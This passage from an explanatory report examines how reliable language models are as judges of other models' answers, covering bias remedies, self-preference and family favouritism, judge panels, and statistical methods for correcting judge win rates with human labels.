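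The distinction also depends on the language. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges lists undue weight on grammar as a bias. That is reasonable in English, where most models write correctly. But in Bashkir or Fijian, bad grammar may be an answer's main flaw, and judges already tend to miss it.

### Warnings and self-review

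The easiest remedy is to warn the judge about bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two other remedies on seven biases, using 500 examples of each bias. In one, self-review, the judge checks its first verdict for signs of a named bias and then decides again. The other uses RBD-8B, a small model that other researchers trained to detect biased verdicts, as an outside critic.

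For length and formatting, the table shows how often the judge chose the correct answer. For order, it shows how often the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

| Judge and bias | No remedy | Warning | Self-review | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, order | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
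| gpt-oss-120b, order | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B, order | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 88.6% |

Warnings had almost no effect on length and formatting, although Yin and colleagues say they bring consistent improvements. Accuracy on formatting fell by two to four answers out of 500 for each of the three judges, which could be chance. Warnings worked much better against fabricated citations, raising Opus's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%.

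Self-review improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except gpt-oss-120b on order. Most of the gains are small, and Opus's order consistency after self-review varies between 91.2% and 92.6% in different parts of the study, so a difference of about a point means little. Gemma gained the most, about 15 points each on length and fabricated citations, followed by gpt-oss-120b, which gained 11 points on fabricated citations.

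The outside critic did the most harm, even though its developers had trained it on order bias. It made all three judges less consistent when the order changed, with Gemma's consistency falling by 23 points, and it lowered every judge's accuracy on formatting.

Self-review works less well if the developer doesn't know which bias to look for. When Yin and colleagues asked Opus to check for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on the length test rose to only 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the instructions named length. They describe general self-review as nearly as effective as naming the bias, which is true for order but not for length.

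The formatting test has a more serious weakness, because the wrong answer always had the professional formatting and the correct one was always plain text. A judge that always chose the plainer answer would score 100%, so a high score doesn't show whether a judge now ignores formatting or penalizes it. Adding pairs in which the correct answer is the well-formatted one would fix this. Yin and colleagues also used questions with known answers, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to creative writing or open-ended conversation.

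Soumik's comparison of nine methods bears more directly on human agreement because it includes 400 of the human votes from MT-Bench. The best method combined an order swap, a list of criteria to score and an instruction to reason step by step. It raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. Flash reached the highest agreement, 71.0% with a kappa of 0.55. Sonnet reached 69.5% and cost about 15 times as much.

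Those gains don't show that the judges became less biased. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Sonnet's agreement by 7.3 points, perhaps because Sonnet read the answers more carefully. The order swap may have helped by producing ties on pairs that people had also called ties.

Another option is to have judges score one answer at a time instead of comparing two. Jeong, Park and colleagues found that length and an authoritative tone sway judges less when they score this way. But in the study of ten Indian languages, GPT-4 agreed with people much less when it scored single answers than when it compared two.

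Most of the test sets behind these remedies are in English. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measures order and length bias across languages without human labels, so a developer can easily check whether a remedy also works in Korean or Hindi. That check may be enough for order bias, since no reader wants the verdict to depend on which answer came first. For length and formatting, the developer also needs to know how much Korean or Hindi speakers like long, structured answers.

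## Whether judges favour their own answers

Swapping the order of the answers can't correct a judge's preference for its own, because the judge will favour its own answer in either position. The preference is also hard to measure. A judge that picks its own answers in 70 of 100 comparisons may be biased, or it may write better answers than its rival. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that self-preference often increases with a model's size and capability, which could reflect either bias or better answers.

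Human votes on the same pairs can separate the two. Suppose people and the judge compare the judge's answers with a rival's on 100 prompts, with these results:

| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer the judge's answer | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| People prefer the rival's answer | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

People also preferred the judge's answers, but gave them a win rate of 60%, so the judge overrated its own answers by 10 percentage points. It chose its own answer in 20 comparisons where people chose the rival's, and the rival's in 10 where people chose the judge's.

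For maths or code, a correct solution can replace the human vote. For open-ended questions, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used verdicts from other language models as gold labels. This is much cheaper than collecting human votes, but the result depends on those models' preferences instead of people's.

### Arena's twelve judges

*Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published by the Arena team on 30 September 2026, compares model judges with Arena's own voters. Twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from that year, including some in which the judge had written one of the answers. According to Han and Kim, who summarise the analysis, most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. Arena's headline finding is that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. The figure is presumably relative, so if voters chose a model's answers in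 40% of its battles, the model would choose them in 68%.

The votes rule out that the judges' answers are simply more popular with people, but they don't show that a judge favours its answers because it wrote them. Judges share some preferences that voters lack, and a model whose answers fit those preferences will do well with every judge, including itself. Suppose voters chose a model's answers 40% of the time, other judges chose them 62% of the time, and the model itself chose them 68% of the time. Only 6 of the 28 extra percentage points would be specific to the model judging its own answers.

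In Han and Kim's data, Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's systems by 10 points more than voters did, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured them by almost 25.

Arena also offers an automatic scoring tool trained on its votes, and says the tool predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading models used as judges. Arena therefore has a commercial interest in how reliable those judges appear.

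### When guessing looks like favouritism

In the example above, the judge chose its own answer on 20 of the 40 pairs where people preferred the rival's. Choosing at random would give the same result on average, so this doesn't show favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the right solution, and will then pick its own wrong answer about half the time.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) use a control to separate guessing from favouritism. They take the prompts on which the judge's own answer lost to a rival model's and replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that also lost to that rival. The judge then compares the substitute with the rival's answer. Suppose there are 40 such prompts, and the judge wrongly picked its own answer on 20 of them and the substitute on 18. Guessing could then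 account for 18 of the 20 wrong choices, leaving 2 that need another explanation, such as favouritism.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

The correction also changes which models look biased. The table shows results for six sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval's open-ended questions. The middle column is the average probability that the judge chose its own losing answer. The last column is how far this exceeds the probability that it chose another model's losing answer.

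| Judge | Chose its own losing answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

Without the control, the smallest models look the most biased and the largest the least, but adding it roughly reverses the order. The smallest models were close to guessing, regardless of who had written the answer. The largest model made fewer mistakes, but it was about twice as likely to choose a losing answer if it had written that answer itself. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the excess likewise rose from 2.8 points for the 3B version to 19.3 for the 72B version.

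The average of 10.4% therefore understates the problem for some capable judges. It also includes judges that preferred other models' losing answers to their own. The clearest case is GPT-4, one of the first models in which researchers reported self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could to some extent tell their own texts from those of people and other models, and that fine-tuned models favoured their own texts more strongly the better they recognized them. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary tests, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own losing summary than another model's.

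Those results depend on language models' judgements of which answers lost. GPT-5 labelled the summaries, and a majority vote of three other language models decided the AlpacaEval labels. Roytburg and colleagues recommend repeating the work with human labels. The correction is more reliable for the maths and code tasks, because their answers were objectively right or wrong. On one set of maths problems, it removed nearly all of the apparent bias on average, although 20 points remained for Qwen2.5-72B.

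Any preference for its own answers that a judge still shows after the correction may be a matter of style. If a judge likes answers that state the conclusion first, and its own answers do that while the substitutes don't, it will prefer its own without recognizing them. When two systems are compared, the effect on the win rate is the same whether or not the judge recognizes its own answers.

### Measuring self-preference without human labels

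*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. It compared only answers of about equal quality, so it did not need a correct verdict for each pair. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point of each other.

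Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, judging each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they had each model compare two equally good answers by other models. They named one answer the target and counted how often the model chose it both times. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates.

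| Model | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

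Eight models clearly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had no clear preference. Yang and colleagues conclude that more capable models often show no less self-preference than weaker ones, and sometimes show more. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was far more biased than its predecessor.

There is stronger evidence that capable judges can be biased than that they are more biased than weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models tested, had the largest preference against its own answers. Some small models scored near zero only because they rarely picked the same answer in both orders. Llama-3.2-3B did so on between 1% and 2% of the baseline pairs, so its score is almost no evidence of whether it is fair. Weak judges looked biased in older studies because their guesses counted as self-preference half the time, but they look neutral here because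 verdicts that change with the order are excluded.

Subtracting the baseline does not remove preferences for length and style, although Yang and colleagues say it does, because every answer takes a turn as the target. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one would choose its own answer 100% of the time. In the baseline, it would choose the longer of two answers, which is the target half the time, so the baseline would be 50%. The method would give this judge a self-preference of 50 percentage points, even though it would have chosen the same answers whoever had written them.

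The scores also depend on GPT-5 and Gemini being right about which answers are equally good. To check this, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality. Their groups matched the automatic scores on whether two answers were equal for 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues chose answers that were hard to separate, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary ones. But if the two scoring models undervalue a quality that readers like and Claude's answers lack, Claude's preference for other models' answers could be closer to readers' preferences than it appears.

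The study's breakdown by task type is unreliable. It reports that the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B has a self-preference on text generation of 86 points in one place and about 34 in another, while the model's overall self-preference is 12 points.

To reduce this bias, Yang and colleagues had the most biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat-Flash-Chat with a bias of about 21 points.

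### Relatives and students of the judge

Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so a judge that favours its own style may also favour the style of the company's other models. *Play Favorites* (2025) tested this by having nine models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral, judge their own and each other's answers to almost 600 prompts, and comparing their scores with expert human ratings. A regression adjusted for how strict each judge was, so that a judge that gave high scores to every model would not appear biased towards its own company's. After this adjustment, judges still favoured their own answers and those of other models from the same company.

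Judges don't always favour answers from their own model family, and when they do, the effect can be small. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories, and found that judges favoured stories from their own family only slightly. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated Anthropic's systems lower than Arena's voters did.

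Judges can also favour models from other companies. Developers often train a small model on a large model's answers, because this costs much less than paying people to write them. The small model can pick up the large one's phrasing and structure, so the large model, or a closely related model, may favour it when judging, a bias researchers call preference leakage.

If a customer asks GPT to compare two Korean companies' chatbots, one trained on 50,000 answers written by GPT and the other on answers written by Korean staff, GPT may favour the first because its style is closer to GPT's own. Hiding the chatbots' names doesn't prevent this, because the style is in the answers. Korean readers might rate the first chatbot lower if that style sounds translated. The customer may have no way of knowing that GPT wrote the training answers, since companies don't always publish where their training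 data came from.

A visible connection between judge and model is easier to avoid. In the test of new Korean words, a GPT model marked the Claude models' definitions so that the main judge, Claude Opus 5, could not favour other Claude models. This creates a smaller problem, because Claude's results then depend on whether the GPT model marks more strictly than Opus. In the study of spoken questions in eight languages, however, the judge and the chatbot in the baseline both came from Cohere, so family favouritism could have raised the baseline's win rate.

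### More verdicts make the error look more certain

Suppose readers like systems X and Y equally, but the judge is related to X and gives it a win rate of 55%. A tester who accepts any lead of more than 1.96 standard errors will reach the wrong conclusion more often as the sample grows:

| Verdicts | Typical 95% interval for X's win rate | Chance of concluding that X is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% to 65% | about 17% |
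| 400 | 50% to 60% | about 50% |
| 1,600 | 53% to 57% | about 98% |
| 10,000 | 54% to 56% | nearly 100% |

The confidence interval measures only how much the result would vary if the same judge saw a different sample of prompts. It doesn't account for the judge's preference for its own answers. With 10,000 verdicts, the interval is very narrow, and that preference shifts it far enough to exclude the true value of 50%.

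The risk from favouritism is greatest when only one of the two systems is related to the judge and their true win rates are close. If X and Y are two versions of the same product, the judge is equally related to both, so most of the favouritism should cancel out. The same is true when GPT-5-mini compares an open model with a modified copy of that model, as in the three-language study.

### Replacing one judge with a panel

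A tester can exclude any judge related to either system, but this can rule out many comparisons when a few companies make most of the systems. Han and Kim calculated that leaving out every comparison involving a system from the judge's own provider would have removed between 31% and 63% of their sample. A common alternative is to take the majority vote of a panel of judges from different companies.

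A panel can deal with self-preference reasonably well if its members favour different systems. If one of three judges is related to a system being compared, the other two can outvote it, but if two are related to that system, the panel is no safer than a single judge.

A panel can't remove preferences that all its members share. The table compares two cases in which each judge is right 70% of the time. In the middle column, the judges' errors are independent. In the last column, they are all wrong on the same 20% of pairs and make independent errors on the rest.

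| Judges on the panel | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |

A panel of three helps almost as much in both cases, but with shared errors no panel can exceed 80%.

Real judges share many errors. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study by Kohli, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, which tested panels on whether one sentence follows from another. The errors of the panel's members were strongly correlated, and the best single judge did as well as the panel or better. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

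effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce the panel to two effective judges.

Arena's analysis provides a more direct test on chatbot answers. Its twelve judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter, and when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. If each judge had matched the voter 60% of the time and their errors had been independent, a unanimous choice would have been right in more than 99% of cases:

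0.6¹² / (0.6¹² + 0.4¹²) = 0.992

The judges' shared tastes may explain only part of the difference, because each battle has only one vote and readers differ. If Arena counted a voter's tie as a disagreement, that would lower the figure further. But the judges' unanimity clearly wasn't strong evidence of what an individual user would choose.

*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that majority voting helped only marginally. Treating an output as suspect if even a few judges flagged it worked better. That rule makes sense for pass-or-fail checks in which judges tend to let bad outputs through, but it has no obvious equivalent in a pairwise comparison, where a vote against one answer is a vote for the other. The largest improvement came from using five human-labelled datasets to estimate each judge's errors, which cut the maximum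 error to 1.2%, about half that of AICET's best panel of 14 models.

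## Using human labels to check and correct a judge

Human labels like the ones AICET used can correct a judge's win rate and show whether the judge is good enough to replace a person.

### From the judge's win rate to the human one

Epidemiologists have long estimated how common a disease is from a test that is sometimes wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same calculation to judges. The tester starts with a calibration sample of pairs on which both people and the judge have given verdicts. In this sample, leaving ties aside, *s* is the share of people's choices of system A that the judge matched, and *t* is the share of their choices of system B that it matched.

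The judge then compares the two systems on a much larger set of pairs without human labels, and A's win rate is *p*. Some of A's wins are pairs that people would also give to A. The others are pairs that people would give to B but the judge gets wrong. If *h* is the win rate that people would give A, then

p = s × h + (1 − t) × (1 − h)

and solving for *h* gives the corrected win rate:

h = (p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

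The formula works only if *s* and *t* add up to more than 1, which means that the judge does better than guessing.

Suppose a developer compares A and B in Hindi and Korean, and the judge picks A in 60% of pairs in both languages. When native speakers prefer A, the judge agrees 85% of the time in both languages. When they prefer B, it agrees 75% of the time in Hindi but only 60% in Korean. A's corrected win rate is then 0.35 / 0.60, or 58%, in Hindi and 0.20 / 0.45, or 44%, in Korean. The table shows how 1,000 pairs in each language lead to the same 60% score from the judge.

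| | Hindi | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 583 | 444 |
| Judge picks A on those pairs | 496 | 378 |
| People prefer B | 417 | 556 |
| Judge picks A on those pairs | 104 | 222 |
| Judge picks A in total | 600 | 600 |

Hindi speakers prefer system A and Korean speakers prefer system B, but the judge's score is the same in both languages. A developer who saw only the two scores would release the wrong system in Korea.

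Lee and colleagues extend the method to more than two verdicts, so it can handle ties. The tester then has to estimate how often the judge returns A, B or tie for each of the three human verdicts. This involves six error rates instead of two, and requires enough labelled examples of each human verdict.

### What 100 or 400 labels can establish

The values of *s* and *t* come from a limited sample, and dividing by s + t − 1 magnifies any error in them. In the Korean example the divisor is 0.45, so an error of one point in the judge's win rate becomes an error of 2.2 points in the corrected one. The approximate standard error is

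√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² × t(1 − t)/b + h² × s(1 − s)/a ) / (s + t − 1)

*n* is the number of pairs that only the judge has compared, *a* is the number of labelled pairs on which people chose A, and *b* is the number on which they chose B. Collecting more verdicts from the judge costs very little, but it shrinks only the first term. Shrinking the other two requires more human labels.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval slightly by adding one success and one failure to the counts behind *s* and *t*. The intervals below use their full formula, with 10,000 judge verdicts and with human labels split equally between A's wins and B's wins.

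| | Judge's win rate | Corrected | 95% interval, 100 labels | 95% interval, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 60% | 58% | 46% to 72% | 52% to 65% |
| Korean | 60% | 44% | 24% to 64% | 34% to 54% |

Four times as many labels make the intervals about half as wide. With 100 labels per language, the developer can't tell which system people prefer in Hindi or Korean. With 400, A's lead in Hindi is clear, but establishing B's lead in Korean would take about 1,400.

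Lee and colleagues tested the correction on early Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for 10% of the pairs. Across 100 random divisions of the data, the correction reduced the average error in the win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

With so much uncertainty, the correction can make a good ranking worse. GPT-4.1 put all six models in the right order in 86% of divisions before the correction, but in only 46% after it. The correction did help two weaker judges, raising Gemini 3 Flash's share from 0% to 37% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 7% to 40%. With 40% of the pairs used for calibration instead of 10%, it also helped GPT-4.1, raising its share from 61% to 75%.

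### When human labels alone are more precise

A developer who has paid for 100 labels could also ignore the judge and calculate the human win rate directly. With 100 randomly chosen pairs, the margin of error would be about 10 points in both languages. The corrected judge has a margin of about 13 points in Hindi and 20 in Korean, so the developer would do better without it.

Lee and colleagues calculated that, if the judge is equally accurate on both systems' wins, its accuracy must exceed about 85.4% before the correction gives a more precise answer than the same number of human labels alone. Just above that level, the correction helps only if the two systems are almost evenly matched. At 90%, it helps as long as the human win rate is between 17% and 83%.

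The researchers checked seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena pairs in which one of the systems was Alpaca-13B, an early open chatbot. None was accurate enough, although the stronger ones came closer. But GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval. They attribute the difference to task difficulty, since the same judge makes fewer mistakes on easier comparisons.

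The correction also lets a developer reuse the labels. A calibration sample of 400 pairs could correct dozens of later tests, while a direct human estimate needs new labels every time. But reusing the labels is safe only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Error rates that don't carry over

The formula assumes that *s* and *t* are the same in the new test as in the calibration sample. How often people prefer A can differ between the two, as long as the judge still correctly identifies the same share of each system's wins.

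Some other methods don't allow even that. The simplest takes A's win rate among people in the sample, subtracts its win rate from the judge, and adds the difference to the judge's win rate in the new test. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of A's wins and 70% of B's. In a sample where people prefer A 75% of the time, the judge also gives A 75%, so the difference is zero. In a new test where people are evenly divided, the judge gives A 60%. The simple method leaves this at 60%, while the correction formula gives the right answer of 50%.

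But error rates can also change, most obviously when the language changes. If the developer had applied the Hindi error rates to the Korean test, the corrected win rate would have been 58% instead of 44%, and the wrong system would still have won.

The judge's error rates also depend on how closely matched the systems are, because close pairs are harder to judge. Suppose that in a sample of unequal systems, the judge picks the same winner as people 90% of the time, whichever system won, but in a test of two similar systems it does so only 70% of the time. If people prefer system A in 60% of the test comparisons, the judge will prefer it in 54%. A correction based on the 90% rate raises this to only 55%.

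Self-preference is more dangerous, because it makes the judge better at recognising one system's wins and worse at recognising the other's. Suppose the judge recognised 80% of both sides' wins in the calibration sample, but system A in the new test comes from the judge's own model family, and the judge now recognises 90% of A's wins and 65% of B's. If people prefer A in 48% of comparisons, the judge will pick A in 61%. Correcting with the old error rates raises this to 69%, which is further from the human figure than the raw score.

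Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style and type of prompt could change the error rates. They suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can be biased or unstable when a judge's accuracy is uneven across a test set, and offers a version of its method that treats different kinds of output separately. But every additional group needs its own human labels.

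The safest option is to have people label a random sample of the pairs in the test itself. These labels cover the language, prompts and systems being tested, so the developer doesn't have to assume that the judge behaves as it did elsewhere.

### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

With labels from the test itself, there is also a more precise way to combine people and the judge:

estimate = people's win rate in the sample + w × (judge's win rate on all pairs − judge's win rate in the sample)

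Suppose Korean speakers label 400 of 10,000 pairs and prefer A in 45% of them. The judge prefers A in 61% of those 400 pairs but in 60% of all 10,000, which suggests that the sample slightly favours A. The corrected estimate is 45% minus *w* times this one-point difference, where the weight *w* is smaller for a weaker judge. Here *w* is about 0.46, so the estimate is 44.5%.

This method uses the judge only to detect whether the labelled sample is unusual, so how much the judge helps depends on how closely its verdicts track people's from pair to pair. With the best weight and a very large number of judge verdicts, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times the variance from human labels alone, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Combining 100 human labels with the judge's verdicts then gives the same precision as 100 / (1 − r²) human labels alone.

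The table compares the margins of error for the three methods, using the same Hindi and Korean examples.

| | Hindi, 100 labels | Hindi, 400 labels | Korean, 100 labels | Korean, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 9.7 points | 4.8 points | 9.7 points | 4.9 points |
| Correction formula | 13.4 points | 6.6 points | 20.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Labels from the test plus the judge | 7.7 points | 3.9 points | 8.7 points | 4.4 points |

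With the right weight, the last method never does worse than human labels alone, but the gain is modest. Adding the judge makes 100 Korean labels about as useful as 126 without it.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better with the same judge's verdicts, however many there are. They also prove that r² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, so a developer using such a judge can save at most half of the human labels.

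The reason is easiest to see when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 10 are wrong. The judge is no more accurate than the system, so it makes at least 10 mistakes when it marks them. The judge's mistakes are then at least as common as the wrong answers that the developer wants to count. How much the judge helps depends on which mistakes it makes:

| The judge's 10 mistakes | Answers it marks wrong | Of those, really wrong | What 100 labels are worth |
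|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 right answers | 20 | 10 | 198 |
| Rejects 5 right answers, accepts 5 wrong ones | 10 | 5 | 132 |
| Accepts all 10 wrong answers | 0 | – | 100 |

In the best case, the judge rejects every wrong answer, but half of its rejections are mistaken. This nearly doubles the value of each human label. In the worst case, the judge approves everything and is useless. It agrees with the human labels 99% of the time in all three cases, so Dorner and colleagues warn that high agreement doesn't guarantee any saving in human labels.

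A judge reduces the number of human labels needed by even less when the new system gets right everything the judge would and more. If the task has only two possible answers and the judge marks the system's answers against its own, 100 human labels combined with the judge's are as useful as at most 112.5 human labels alone. Without human labels, the judge would rank such systems in reverse order, because the best one disagrees with it most often. By contrast, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made random errors ranked models on the MMLU exam almost perfectly.

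Dorner and colleagues' proof of the limit of one half includes pairwise comparisons in arena tests, where a system's "accuracy" is its win rate. Two closely matched systems each win about half the time, so any useful judge agrees with people more often than that, and the proof's condition no longer holds. The limit set by the correlation still applies. If the systems are evenly matched and the judge recognises both sides' wins equally well, 100 labels are worth at most 119 when the judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs, 156 at 80%, 196 at 85% and 526 at 95%. The limit reaches 200 at 85.4%, the level at which the correction formula only breaks even.

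GPT-4 came close to doubling the value of a label for some of the six models in MT-Bench, but did not do so for any of them. On MMLU, the best judges of 2024 doubled it only when judging Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Dividing the exam into its 57 subjects made little difference. GPT-4 did not double the value of a label in any subject when judging two stronger models, and Claude more than doubled it in only 6 subjects when judging GPT-4.

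A judge that is clearly better than the system it evaluates can save more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the system, it can at most quadruple the value of those labels, rather than double it. A judge can also save more when the task is much easier to check than to do, or when it has been specially trained on plentiful human data. Fluency in a low-resource language is probably not much easier to check than to produce, since models that write Bashkir badly also tend to miss mistakes in it.

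### Comparing the judge with a left-out person

A developer may also want to know whether the judge could take a human rater's place. The alternative annotator test, the leave-one-out comparison that Calderon and colleagues recommend, answers this pair by pair. Suppose Mina, Juno and Sora judge five pairs:

| Pair | Mina | Juno | Sora | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | B | A |
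| 3 | B | B | B | A |
| 4 | A | B | B | A |
| 5 | B | B | A | B |

We first leave out Sora. On pair 2, the judge agrees with both Mina and Juno while Sora agrees with neither, so the judge gets a point. On pair 3, Sora gets the point. On pair 4, the judge and Sora each agree with one of the other two people, so both get a point. The judge does at least as well as Sora on four of the five pairs (80%), and Sora does at least as well as the judge on three (60%).

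If we leave out Mina or Juno, the judge again scores 80%, but the person left out scores 100%, because that person matches the others at least as well as the judge does on every pair, and better on pair 3.

Because a judge is cheaper than a person, the test subtracts an allowance from the person's score. Calderon and colleagues used 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd workers. The judge wins against a person if its score is significantly above that reduced score, and it passes if it wins against at least half of the people. Five pairs are too few to establish anything, but if the same pattern continued over 100 pairs, the judge would fail because it would win against only one of the three people, Sora.

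The test is stricter than a comparison of agreement rates. On the MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy was 68%, slightly above the 66% agreement between experts. But with a basic prompt, none of the six judges, including GPT-4o, won against any of the three experts. Each expert had labelled only about 82 pairs, so a judge almost as good as an expert could fail by chance. A judge that fails isn't necessarily worse than a person, but the evidence doesn't yet justify replacing people with it.

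The original test needs the same people to label every pair, which rarely happens in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly samples items at random, takes three or more human labels for each, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if it is unlikely to increase disagreement by more than 10%. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60, where 1 is perfect, agreement in the panel that includes the judge has to stay above 0.56.

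Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough, but each needs at least three human labels, so a public arena with one vote per battle can't use the test. The researchers also advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is too little shared judgement for a judge to match.

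A judge can pass the test on a mixed group of people while disagreeing with a minority of them, so the researchers suggest testing within each group when that disagreement matters. A multilingual product would need a separate test for each language. If three people each judge 100 pairs per language, that requires 300 verdicts per language, or 3,000 for ten languages.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce that cost by choosing which items people label. The method draws 20 random subsets and calculates how well the judge agrees with several other models on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value on the full dataset. Over 15 datasets of scored texts, this method needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection to estimate the judge's reliability equally well. It relies on other models to identify typical subsets, so it may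 work less well in languages where models all miss things that native speakers notice.

### How pooled labels flatter a judge

Comparing a judge with pooled labels, but people with one another, overstates how well the judge does relative to people, as it did in the study of ten Indian languages. A judge can even appear better than the raters when it is worse than every one of them. Suppose three people each pick the better answer 75% of the time and a judge picks it 70% of the time, all independently. Any two of the people agree on 62.5% of answer pairs. The majority verdict of all three is right 84% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 64% of pairs.

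*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in three sets of software-engineering ratings. Three to nine people had scored each code summary, commit message (a note explaining a change to a program) or piece of code. The original studies had compared judges with the median score. The new study instead held out one person at a time and compared that person's scores with the median of the others. The best judge from each original study was below this human level overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges.

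Some of the judges had seemed to outperform people on the items that people disputed most. GPT-4 seemed better than people at judging how well disputed commit messages explained the reason for a change, but its advantage shrank once the human comparison was fair. The way researchers select disputed items can explain part of the advantage that remains in such cases. An item counts as disputed because its raters gave very different scores, so each rater is bound to agree poorly with the others. The judge's score doesn't affect the selection, so it can fall near the middle of the raters' scores.

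To test this, the researchers treated one human rater as the judge. They used only the other raters to decide which items were disputed, then compared the held-out rater with them. On disputed code summaries, this rater showed the same apparent advantage over the others as GPT-4-turbo had in judging content. GPT-4-turbo's advantage was therefore not evidence that it judged better than people.

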